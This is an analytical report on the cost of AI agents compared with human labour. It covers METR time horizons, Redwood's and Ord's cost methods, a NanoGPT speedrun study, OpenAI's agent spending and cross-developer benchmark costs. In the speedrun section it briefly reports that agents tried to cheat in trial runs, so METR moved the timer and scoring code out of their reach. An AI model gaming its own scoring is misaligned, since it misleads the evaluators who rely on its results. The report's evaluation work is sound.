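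Finally, Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot (where the correlation was weak) and at the saturation point. He argued that if this relationship continued, agents would become affordable for a task only some time after METR's trend showed they could first do it, and that this delay would keep growing.

### Weaknesses that Ord acknowledged

The most serious weakness is that METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. He suspected that the true costs of OpenAI's models were several times lower, and warned against relying on the finding that they cost as much as human labour.

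An error in the price per token shifts a model's whole curve sideways but doesn't change its shape. GPT-5 therefore costs about nine times as much per hour on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute tasks, whatever the correct price is. The comparison between models is less reliable. o3 and GPT-5 have both long horizons and high costs, so they account for much of the correlation between the two, which would weaken if their costs were lower.

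Some curves also jump at the end because the agent did not submit an answer until its budget had almost run out. It must have been making progress while its curve looked flat. A similar METR chart, published with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, uses tokens instead of dollars and covers more models. Longer horizons still went with higher token use there, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller, which supports Ord's suspicion about the prices.

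Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date, though he listed this among the things a fuller analysis should do. His evidence that costs are rising over time comes from comparing a handful of models.

### Larger tasks, or more spending per hour of work?

The cost of running an AI agent can rise because it does larger tasks or because it uses more computation for each hour of human work it replaces. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that people were confusing the two. Models now do tasks that would take a person longer, and longer tasks need more tokens. Models may also be using more computation per hour of human work replaced, and Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for that increase.

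Suppose a person earns $100 an hour, and last year's best model did one-hour tasks for $3 each. This year's best model does four-hour tasks. If each costs $12, the cost per task has quadrupled, but the model still costs 3% as much as the person, and the same kind of progress can continue indefinitely. If each costs $48, the model now costs 12% as much as the person. Another such step would raise that to 48%, and one more would make the model almost twice as expensive as the person.

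Greenblatt expects each model's cost to rise at first in proportion to task length, as it does for people, and then to rise faster. In subjects where answers are easy to check, he expects a wide range in which doubling the task length takes about eight times as much computation. Human cost only doubles, so each doubling in that range quadruples the model's cost relative to a human's. A model that starts the range at 3% of human cost would be more expensive than a human after three doublings.

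Greenblatt suggested redrawing the chart with the cost ratio on the horizontal axis instead of dollars. The part where cost grows in proportion to task length becomes a nearly vertical line. A new model that extends this line upwards can do longer tasks at the same ratio, while one that improves mostly on the right-hand side of the chart needs a higher ratio to do them. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly upwards. He named the gold-medal-standard results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception, because some of the key advances there probably involved using far more computation relative to human cost. His essay made Ord's question more precise but didn't answer it, because the charts used invented data.

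Ord replied in the comments that he thought Greenblatt's idea had merit, but he wasn't sure the essay had drawn the line in the right place. In METR's data, the early part of the curves rose even more steeply than Greenblatt assumed, with a slope that Ord judged by eye to be 5 or more for some models. At a slope of 5, doubling the budget multiplies the horizon by 32. Ord also pointed out that OpenAI's newer reasoning models did not beat the older ones at every budget, because their curves crossed. The exception was o1-preview, which was worse at every budget.

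He added that even when a new model is better at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point can still be more expensive, both in dollars and in dollars per hour. This is true of the saturation point, but while the sweet spot can move to a larger budget, its hourly cost cannot rise. At the budget where the old model was cheapest per hour, the new model achieves at least as long a horizon for the same money, so its lowest hourly cost is no higher. If sweet spots are getting more expensive per hour, new models must be worse than old ones at some budgets, and a buyer with short tasks can save money by staying with the older model.

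Greenblatt's main objection was that the chart relied on cutting off runs that METR had set up for a large budget. An agent told to finish for $5 would work differently from one stopped at $5. GPT-5 looks especially bad at low budgets because it often left part of the task until its budget had nearly run out. Ord agreed that this was a good point. Cunningham's survey of metrics for METR likewise says that cutting one run short at different points is equivalent to running the agent at several budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to come. He writes that testers should ideally tell both agents and people their budget and how they will be scored.

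### Redwood's analysis of individual runs

Redwood Research estimated the cost of each run in METR's published records by multiplying the number of tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices on the marketplace OpenRouter. It then divided this cost by the human cost METR gives for the task, and used the resulting ratios in three tests.

Redwood calculated each model's median ratio of AI cost to human cost, using successful runs on tasks roughly 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models and showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Narrower and wider ranges of task length gave similar results. Ratios at the 80% horizon were also well below 1, though o1-preview and o1 were unusually expensive.

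Redwood next tested whether expensive successes on long tasks were raising the horizon. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. But agents fail most long tasks, and the few they solve are probably ones that happen to need little work, so Redwood did not conclude that agents are more efficient at long tasks.

The last test put a cap on spending. Redwood defined the affordable 50% horizon as the longest task for which

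P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

and fitted a separate curve for each of the two probabilities, because success becomes less likely on longer tasks while a successful run becomes more likely to be affordable. The caps ranged from a quarter of human cost to a thirty-second.

The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every cap and with no cap, which is a 12- to 16-fold increase a year. The 80% horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. The tightest caps ruled out some models, but enough recent ones remained that the trend barely changed. If most of the progress had come from rising spending relative to wages, capping spending at 3% of wages should have slowed it considerably.

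### Why GPT-5 cost $1.29 by one method and over $10 by the other

Redwood estimates that GPT-5's median cost was $1.29 when it succeeded at tasks that take a person one to two hours. That is 0.7% of the cost of paying a person $120 an hour for a 90-minute task. Under Ord's method, the spending cap has to exceed $10 before GPT-5's time horizon reaches one to two hours.

The gap arises because Ord's method uses the maximum allowed cost of a run, while Redwood's uses the actual cost. For example, an agent might always spend $1 for each hour a task would take a human. If it solves every one-hour task, half of the two-hour tasks and a few four-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. With a $2 cap, its successes on four-hour tasks would count as failures because they cost $4 each, so the fitted curve would become steeper and the horizon would drop below two hours. Restoring the two-hour horizon requires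 a $4 cap. Dividing $4 by two hours gives an hourly cost of $2, although the agent spent only $1 per hour.

Redwood found that GPT-5 followed this pattern, with its horizon growing from about 30 seconds to about 3.5 hours as the cost cap rose. Below $1, most of the growth came from successes on tasks of up to 16 minutes. Above $10, it came mostly from expensive successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which raised the horizon from about two hours to its maximum. Costs also vary between runs on tasks of the same length, and a cap has to cover the expensive runs as well as the typical ones.

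Redwood then applied a version of Ord's method to its own data, using the budget at which each model reached 95% of its full horizon. The implied hourly costs ranged from $5 to $59. The median costs of successful runs near the horizon were 9 to 64 times lower, and the means were also much lower.

With Redwood's prices, even Ord's approach puts every model at less than half of $120 an hour, so the claim that some agents cost as much as engineers does not hold. The trend is also in doubt. The comparison between models would still be sound if the method overstated every model's cost by the same factor, but the overstatement varies sevenfold from model to model, which is large relative to the twelvefold range in hourly costs.

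METR's revision of its task set accounts for a small part of the disagreement. Ord used the original time horizons, but in January 2026 METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and for o3 from 94 to 121 minutes. If nothing else had changed, the longer horizon would have lowered o3's hourly cost from $350 to about $270.

### Adding the cost of failures

The 3% figure covers only runs that succeeded, but a buyer pays for the failures too. If a success costs c, a failure costs f and the chance of success is p, the cost-of-pass defined earlier works out as

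cost per success = c + f × (1 − p) / p

The table starts from a success that costs 3% of a person's pay for the task.

| Chance of success | Failures cost the same as successes | Failures cost 3 times as much | Failures cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 12% | 33% |
| 20% | 15% | 39% | 123% |

At the 50% horizon, including failed attempts at least doubles the ratio of agent cost to human cost, unless failures cost less than successes. Agents come close to human cost only when they spend very heavily on failures or take on tasks well beyond their horizon. On the curve that links success rate to task length, with the β of 0.5 assumed earlier, agents succeed 20% of the time on tasks nearly seven times as long as their horizon.

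Redwood checked whether including failed runs changed its result. The median ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which had high costs on tasks they didn't solve. Most other models' ratios hardly changed, and there was still no upward trend. But medians don't fully show how expensive agents are, because a few very expensive failures can add a lot to a company's total bill without changing the median.

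The capped horizons account for failures better. Suppose a company stops every run once it has cost 1/32 of the person's pay. At the affordable 50% horizon, half of the runs succeed within that limit. If retries are independent, each success takes two attempts on average, so its average cost, including failures, is at most 2/32, or about 6%, of the person's pay.

Retries are often not independent, as GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon showed. A company can avoid relying on retries by letting the agent try once and giving the task to a person if it fails. Let a be the cost of the attempt and v the cost of checking it, both as shares of the person's pay. The expected cost is then

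a + v + (1 − p)

which is cheaper than using the person from the start whenever a + v is less than p. With an attempt at 3% and a 50% chance of success, the company saves money as long as checking costs less than 47% of what the work itself would cost. So the agent's bill matters little here. The total is at least 53% of the human cost, and almost all of it is wages for the tasks the agent failed.

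### Prices, scaffolds and human times

METR's records give only the total number of tokens for most runs, so Redwood assumed that half were input and half were output. Even if every token had been output, which is priced higher, a model's true cost would be less than twice the estimate, because the average of the two prices is more than half the output price.

The error could be much larger in the other direction. At Claude Opus 4.8's list prices, an equal split between input and output tokens averages $15 per million tokens. If the tokens were 99% cache reads and 1% output, the average would be about 75 cents. Agents do reread a lot of cheap input, although METR's totals may not include all of it. This error could hide a rising trend if older agents used mostly input and newer ones mostly output. Redwood found its estimates reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few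 tasks.

One known error in the cost estimates hides part of a rise. OpenRouter listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price, which doubles the estimated cost of that older model and makes later models look less expensive by comparison. A twofold error for one model is small next to the growth in horizons, but a claim that there is no trend at all depends on details like this.

The scaffolds differed as well. METR has changed its software over the years, and Redwood couldn't find data that kept it constant. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new systems, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old system to 78 with the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In a task-by-task comparison, o3 scored significantly better with the old system, so at least that difference is probably not due to chance. These results measure success rather than cost, which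 could vary more because the scaffold determines how much of the history an agent rereads at each turn. Redwood argues that scaffolds would have to change costs severalfold to affect its conclusion.

Both analyses also depend on METR's figures for how long people take, which probably make agents look cheaper relative to people than they are. METR says its task times are likely to be longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the people it hires start with no knowledge of the project. If someone familiar with the code needs half as long, the agent's cost relative to the person's doubles. Most of the times for tasks of eight hours or more are estimates. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had measured people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of that length.

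A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If the same were true of METR's own tasks, each usable result at the 50% horizon would take four attempts on average instead of two. An agent that costs 3% of human pay per attempt would then cost 12% per usable result.

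Each of these corrections roughly doubles the ratio, and together they could raise it from 3% to between 10% and 50%. That would matter to a buyer who also has to pay for checking. But the corrections would make the ratio rise over time only if they had grown from one generation of models to the next, and there is no evidence of that for most of them.

### Three measures and the questions they answer

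| | Ord's hourly cost | Redwood's cost of successes | Redwood's capped horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money counted | The most that any run may cost | The estimated cost of each successful run | A limit set as a share of human pay |
| Failures | They shorten the horizon, but their cost doesn't enter the average | Left out of the main figure | They shorten the horizon, and the limit bounds their cost |
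| Question answered | How much must a buyer be ready to spend on a single task to get the model's full horizon? | What does a typical success near the horizon cost, compared with a person? | How fast is the length of tasks that agents can do cheaply growing? |

Ord's measure is the right one for deciding how long a task to give a particular model. His chart shows that the last part of a model's horizon costs far more than the rest, and Redwood's reply doesn't contradict this. The capped horizon is the best of the three measures for judging whether agents as a whole are getting more expensive relative to people. It includes failures, doesn't depend on a few expensive runs, and shows rapid progress at a small fraction of human pay.

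A model's cost relative to human labour varies with task length. In his survey for METR, Cunningham notes that this ratio is constant only if the agent's curve of performance against spending has the same shape as the human one but is shifted to the left. He thinks the agent's curve flattens earlier on most tasks today, so agents are better value at low budgets and people at high ones. The Decoder reported that, on one machine-learning problem, METR found that the curves cross at budgets from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

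### Costs since early 2026

Ord commented on a draft of Redwood's reply, but Redwood still reached the opposite conclusion. METR continued to publish time horizons for new models, including GPT-5.4 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but its results page doesn't give their costs in dollars. None of the research notes METR had listed by mid-November 2026 updates the chart Ord used.

The nearest substitute is Artificial Analysis' cost per task, which rose about 3.9-fold for the leading model between early June and 9 November 2026, after adjusting for changes to the index. That figure mostly compares old and new leaders on the same tasks, for which a person's charge would not have changed, so the ratio of AI to human cost on those tasks must have risen by about as much. In Greenblatt's terms, this is inference scaling. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that record holders' costs rose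 3- to 18-fold per year before November 2025 also comes from fixed sets of tasks.

Those increases are compatible with a flat ratio at the horizon. Redwood found that the ratio among successful runs falls as tasks get longer, so a new model with a longer horizon can cost more than its predecessor on a one-hour task and still have the same ratio at its own horizon. It is unknown whether this continued to hold for the models of late 2026. If the ratio at the horizon rose 3.9-fold, it would have gone from 3% to about 12%, before accounting for failures. Most of the increase came from Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, and buyers can choose a lower setting.

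## At what budget do people still beat agents at machine-learning research?

METR has compared agents with people at different budgets on only one research problem, in a study published in July 2026. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six models tested, was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300, and a person was better value above that. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress at any budget, so a person was always better value.

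The cost ratios in the previous section came from tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Much machine-learning research is more open-ended. Someone who wants a model to train faster can always look for another 1% speedup, and how much they gain depends on how long they keep looking.

A tester can turn a problem like this into a pass-or-fail task by setting a threshold, such as the speed a person reached after eight hours. But an agent that narrowly misses the threshold gets the same mark as one that did nothing. The result also depends on how much the tester lets the agent spend on both experiments and tokens.

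### Where the two curves cross

METR's expenditure horizon compares people and agents at the same budget, using the whole range of scores. It is the largest budget x at which the agent's improvement, s_A(x), still matches the improvement people make with the same money, s_H(x).

To find the horizon, METR lets an agent work on the problem for days and records its best result at each level of spending. It then estimates what a further improvement costs when people do the work. METR treats that cost as constant over a short stretch, so the human curve is a straight line, s_H(x) = x / k, where x is spending and k is the cost of a 1% improvement. Agents' curves tend to rise quickly and then flatten. If an agent's curve has flattened at g percent by the time it meets the human line, the horizon is roughly k × g.

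The agent in this table is invented, and k is $2,500.

| Spent on the agent | Improvement | Cost of the same improvement from people | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.9% | $2,250 | $1,750 |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | $2,750 | $750 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |

At the $3,000 horizon, using the agent saves a buyer nothing compared with paying people. The buyer saves the most by spending around $500 on the agent and then switching to people, because after that point another 1% improvement costs more from the agent than from a person. METR also defines this largest saving as a metric, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to describe and estimate.

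The measure works only if the curves for agents and people cross. They crossed in two earlier studies, RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and PaperBench (2025), in which agents try to reproduce published research. In both, agents led at small budgets and people led at large ones, though neither study used the crossing point to grade the agents. If agents came to lead at every budget, the horizon would no longer exist. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI development, it would meet many companies' definitions of automated AI research.

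### What people charge for a 1% improvement

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed text dataset to train a 124-million-parameter model until it reaches a set accuracy at predicting the next token. They may change almost anything about how the model trains. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

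The models are tiny by current standards, but the work resembles part of what AI companies do. One entrant invented the Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which is now widely used.

METR's estimate of what human work costs depends partly on people's memories. It interviewed two entrants who together held 25 of the records, and asked about six of those in detail. The six improved training time by 9.8% in total and took about 142 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code and the discussion around it. For records since January 2025, the model estimated about 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates were too low for the six records that METR could check, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, roughly a junior AI researcher's pay, that comes to $2,400 per 1%,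 which METR rounded to $2,500.

Early in the contest, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, because entrants were mostly adopting techniques that others had developed. From the nineteenth record onwards, the price of a 1% improvement was stable, even though the training time fell by more than half.

The $2,500 figure could easily be too low. The correction factor of 1.58 comes from only six records, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. One entrant also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general, which METR didn't count. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record reported in the interviews. METR also left out computing costs, but these were small, with each of the two entrants spending about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

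### What the agents achieved

METR ran six agents, each on a different model, starting from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and run experiments in parallel. A run could last five days and cost up to $10,000. Because agents often declare themselves finished early, the software pushed them to continue. In trial versions, agents had tried to cheat, so METR put the timer and the scoring code out of their reach.

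Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. Even if tokens had been free, most runs would have cost at most about 30% less. Token prices, the main concern elsewhere in this report, matter much less when an agent has to train a model to test its idea.

The agents' own records overstated their progress. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had made real gains, with horizons between $600 and $3,300.

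Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, the equivalent of one or two human records. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have cut it by about 4%.

The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes these two agents had made, and would have accepted around 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads training data, which the agent made after studying how long each training step took. One rejected change, from Opus 4.8, continued training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the model reached the target. Such tricks are fitted so closely to the contest's exact target that they would be fragile anywhere else.

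Most of the accepted changes adjusted settings, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought less useful for other models. People's entries more often change the model's design, so a 1% improvement from a person is probably more useful than a 1% improvement from an agent to a company that wants to train a larger model.

### How firm is the $3,300?

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. METR recalculated the horizon for two other prices. The table adds the improvement at which the curves cross, which is the horizon divided by the price.

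| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 horizon | Improvement there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Improvement there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

A tenfold change in the human price moves Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR argues that the improvement at the crossing is steadier than the dollar figure, because agents' curves flatten. That is true for human prices between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agents have already found most of what they will find, but not between $1,000 and $2,500. If people could deliver a 1% improvement for $1,000, both agents would fall behind almost at once. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on the run, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would have found little else with further spending.

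METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since the agents had constant access to 32 chips and probably ran more experiments than they needed. Even if the same run had cost a tenth as much, so that Opus 4.8 reached its 1.5% for about $1,000, its horizon would have risen only to about $3,750 unless it went on to find further improvements. The saving would have changed much more, because $3,750 worth of improvement would have cost about $1,000 instead of $10,000.

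Each model had only one run, so nobody knows how much luck affected which ideas each agent tried. METR's error bands cover only the noise in measuring training times.

Training data could also skew the results. METR first started some agents from a record set in November 2024 but had to discard those runs as evidence because the models had information about later records. Opus 4.7, for instance, set out to apply "known speedrun improvements". When METR asked the models about records after the 78th, none could name any. But Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the contest, and it's unclear which way such training would bias the results. METR warns in one place that it would make the horizon too short and in another that it would make the agent look too good.

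The study's largest limitation is that it tests only one problem, which METR chose partly for convenience. The problem has a single numerical score, progress on it has been steady, and testing an idea takes minutes. METR acknowledges that these simplifications could make agents look more useful than they are. By contrast, checking a change to how a company trains its largest models may take millions of dollars of computation. On the other hand, the study covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent may do better than either alone.

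### Why two runs don't give twice the gain

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget will not necessarily win by the same margin on $10,000, even if the buyer runs it ten times. METR explains this with an "apple-picking model", in which the possible improvements are apples on a tree. The agent picks quickly but can reach only some of them, while people pick slowly but can reach many more.

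Suppose an agent can find only twelve improvements of 0.1% each, and finds ten of them with its first $1,000. A second run that builds on the first can add at most 0.2%, whatever its budget. If the second run starts from the original program instead, it will mostly find the same ten improvements, which add nothing to the first run's result.

The model implies that an agent's performance relative to people depends on how much work agents have already done on the problem, but not on how much people have done. METR's starting point already contained some changes that AI had produced, including all of the 72nd record. The agents therefore probably had less left to find than on a problem that only people had worked on, where their horizons might be longer.

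Cheaper tokens or experiments get an agent to its limit for less money, but only a more capable model can raise the limit. METR doesn't take the apple-picking model literally, and its data don't quite fit a hard limit. The curves for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept rising into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of spending adding roughly the same amount. People are still better value as spending grows because, by METR's account, each additional dollar spent on them adds the same amount.

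Newer models may have already raised the limit. The horizon for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to $2,300 with GPT-5.5. METR does not appear to have repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are both considerably stronger than the models it tested.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Budgets are much larger at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026. That figure comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises a report OpenAI published in November. The daily amount is slightly more than GPT-5.5's entire horizon on the speedrun. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

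In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median at just over $600 per researcher per day in mid-August, and it roughly quadrupled in about two months after that. This fits the rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which Epoch AI published on 5 October. Emberson's method allows the growth rate to change at some date, so the monthly doubling describes only the recent past. It can't continue for long, because another year of it would take the median to about $10 million per researcher per day.

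Part of the rise may reflect higher token prices. Willison (2026) guessed in *Research acceleration* that a jump in late July came from researchers getting access to GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI later charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the figures use those prices for researchers' tokens, spending could have risen considerably without the agents doing any more work.

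Agents also succeed more often at the tasks researchers give them. The estimates below, which The Rundown AI took from OpenAI's November report, count only tasks the agent finished without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

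### Willingness to pay is not the same as returns

The spending shows that OpenAI considers agents worth a lot of computing capacity. At METR's rate of $150 an hour for a junior researcher, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents cost twice as much as the researcher would. OpenAI probably pays well above that rate, which would lower the ratio.

List prices also overstate what OpenAI pays, because it doesn't pay itself the profit margin. But when researchers use computing capacity, OpenAI can't sell that capacity to customers or use it for training. If capacity is scarce, the list price may be close to the value of what OpenAI gives up.

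OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the team were smaller for the same three months and each person cost $1,200 a day, 40% of the payroll would be $480 per team member per day, a fifth of what the median researcher's agents cost at list prices. A researcher would have to cost $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year, for the payroll savings to match the cost of the agents. The comparison is crude because the question was hypothetical and a researcher can be worth much more to a company than their pay. But the answers don't show that agents are worth their list price.

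The usage figures are even weaker evidence about returns. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase, but an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. Success rates also rose, but some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks suit agents, since they choose what to delegate and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. In interviews, researchers still complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

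Use is also uneven. In mid-August the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of tokens a day, over ten times the median. Fortune (2026) attributed the gap to a few people being comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. Spending data can't show whether the heavy users get more for the money or are just less careful with tokens they don't pay for themselves. If they do get more, the median will keep rising as others copy them.

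OpenAI cautioned in September that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures indicate. As agents take over some steps, the steps they can't do become the bottleneck, and experiments still need chips. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

The closest thing to a measure of returns is an estimate for a different company, Anthropic. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Unlike figures for spending or completed tasks, this estimate measures a gain in output. But it didn't come from a controlled experiment, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the estimate doesn't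 include the cost of the assistance.

OpenAI's high spending is compatible with METR's low horizons. A laboratory has thousands of separate problems, and a researcher who spends $100 on each of 24 small jobs may be well within the agents' horizon on all of them. In the apple-picking model, spreading money over many problems is the right way to use an agent that runs out of ideas on any single one. People at OpenAI also guide the work, and in the six months to August they stepped in at least once on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

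Some evidence suggests that agents are running out of ideas less quickly. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training. The speedrun is also a pre-training problem, but in July METR's agents had mostly contributed adjustments to its settings.

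## How much do developers differ in cost for the same score?

One company's model can cost about ten times as much as another's for nearly the same score, although the difference between rival companies' top models is more commonly about a factor of two. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and cost 1.6 times as much per task. Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost, according to Artificial Analysis. Opus 5.5 then cost almost 11 times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored slightly lower.

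### Nearly equal scores on the Intelligence Index

The table below uses the latest version of the index, version 5. It mixes results from versions 5.0 and 5.0.1, but the revision made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's score and cost stayed the same, and Opus 5.5's score rose from 58 to 59.

| Developer | Model | Effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | 65 | $26.54 |
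| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Highest | 58 | $10.04 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Highest | 57 | $6.24 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Highest | 57 | About $0.94 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Second-highest | 50 | $10.85 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Lowest | 43 | $1.42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Lowest | 38 | $4.47 |
| Meta | Muse Ember | Highest | 36 | $0.14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Second-highest | 34.5 | $0.25 |

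Lower on the scale, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 43 points at its lowest setting, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at medium effort. Even Fable 5.1's cheapest setting cost $4.47, so it cost at least three times as much as GPT-6 Astra for the same score. Among the cheapest models, Haiku 5.5 cost 1.8 times as much as Muse Ember and scored slightly lower.

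Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It was not on the efficient frontier in mid-November.

Results from July cover more companies. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the costs of several new models on version 4.1 that month, and a chart that Willison reproduced a few weeks later gives approximate scores for some of the others.

| Developer | Model | Score | Cost per task |
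|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $2.03 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | About $0.52 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Above 50 | Roughly $0.40 or more |
| Z.AI (China) | GLM-5.2 | Above 50 | $0.32 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | Above 50 | $0.31 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
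| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | About $0.03 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 per task, in the same range as Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Fable 5 cost 2.6 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for one more point. Kimi K3 cost about 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored two points lower, so the two offered similar value. The widest cost gap between models with similar scores was among the cheapest models, where Luna cost about 7.5 times as much as DeepSeek's model for one more point. If anything, that ratio is slightly too low, because the DeepSeek result came a day after Artificial Analysis made a change to its method on 30 July that slightly raised cost estimates.

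Whenever Anthropic and OpenAI models had similar scores on the index in 2026, Anthropic's model cost more. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $1.78 per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.99 for GPT-5.5, which scored one point lower. In September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, and Fable 5.1 cost 2.3 times as much. Anthropic's model also cost more in November 2025. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported that a full run of the index then cost $1,498 on Claude Opus 4.5, $1,201 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and $859 on GPT-5.1.

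Two models with the same overall score can perform very differently on the work a particular buyer needs. Artificial Analysis also scores models in six professional fields. In early November, Grok 4.7 was five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in strategy and operations, but 12 points behind it in engineering. A cost comparison at the same score would therefore compare each model with different competitors depending on the field.

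### Do other benchmarks put developers in the same order?

OpenAI also costs less than Anthropic for the same score on coding, but the gap is smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents at about 60% of the cost, compared with about 40% on the Intelligence Index. In the same week, Anthropic's model therefore cost about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI's for an equal score on coding and about 2.3 times as much on the Intelligence Index.

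Google did much better on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that in early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 77.1% of the puzzles at $0.96 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort solved 69.2% at $3.47. Opus 4.6 cost 3.6 times as much per attempt and four times as much per solved puzzle ($5.01 against $1.25). Despite this lead, Google had no model on the Intelligence Index's cost frontier that November.

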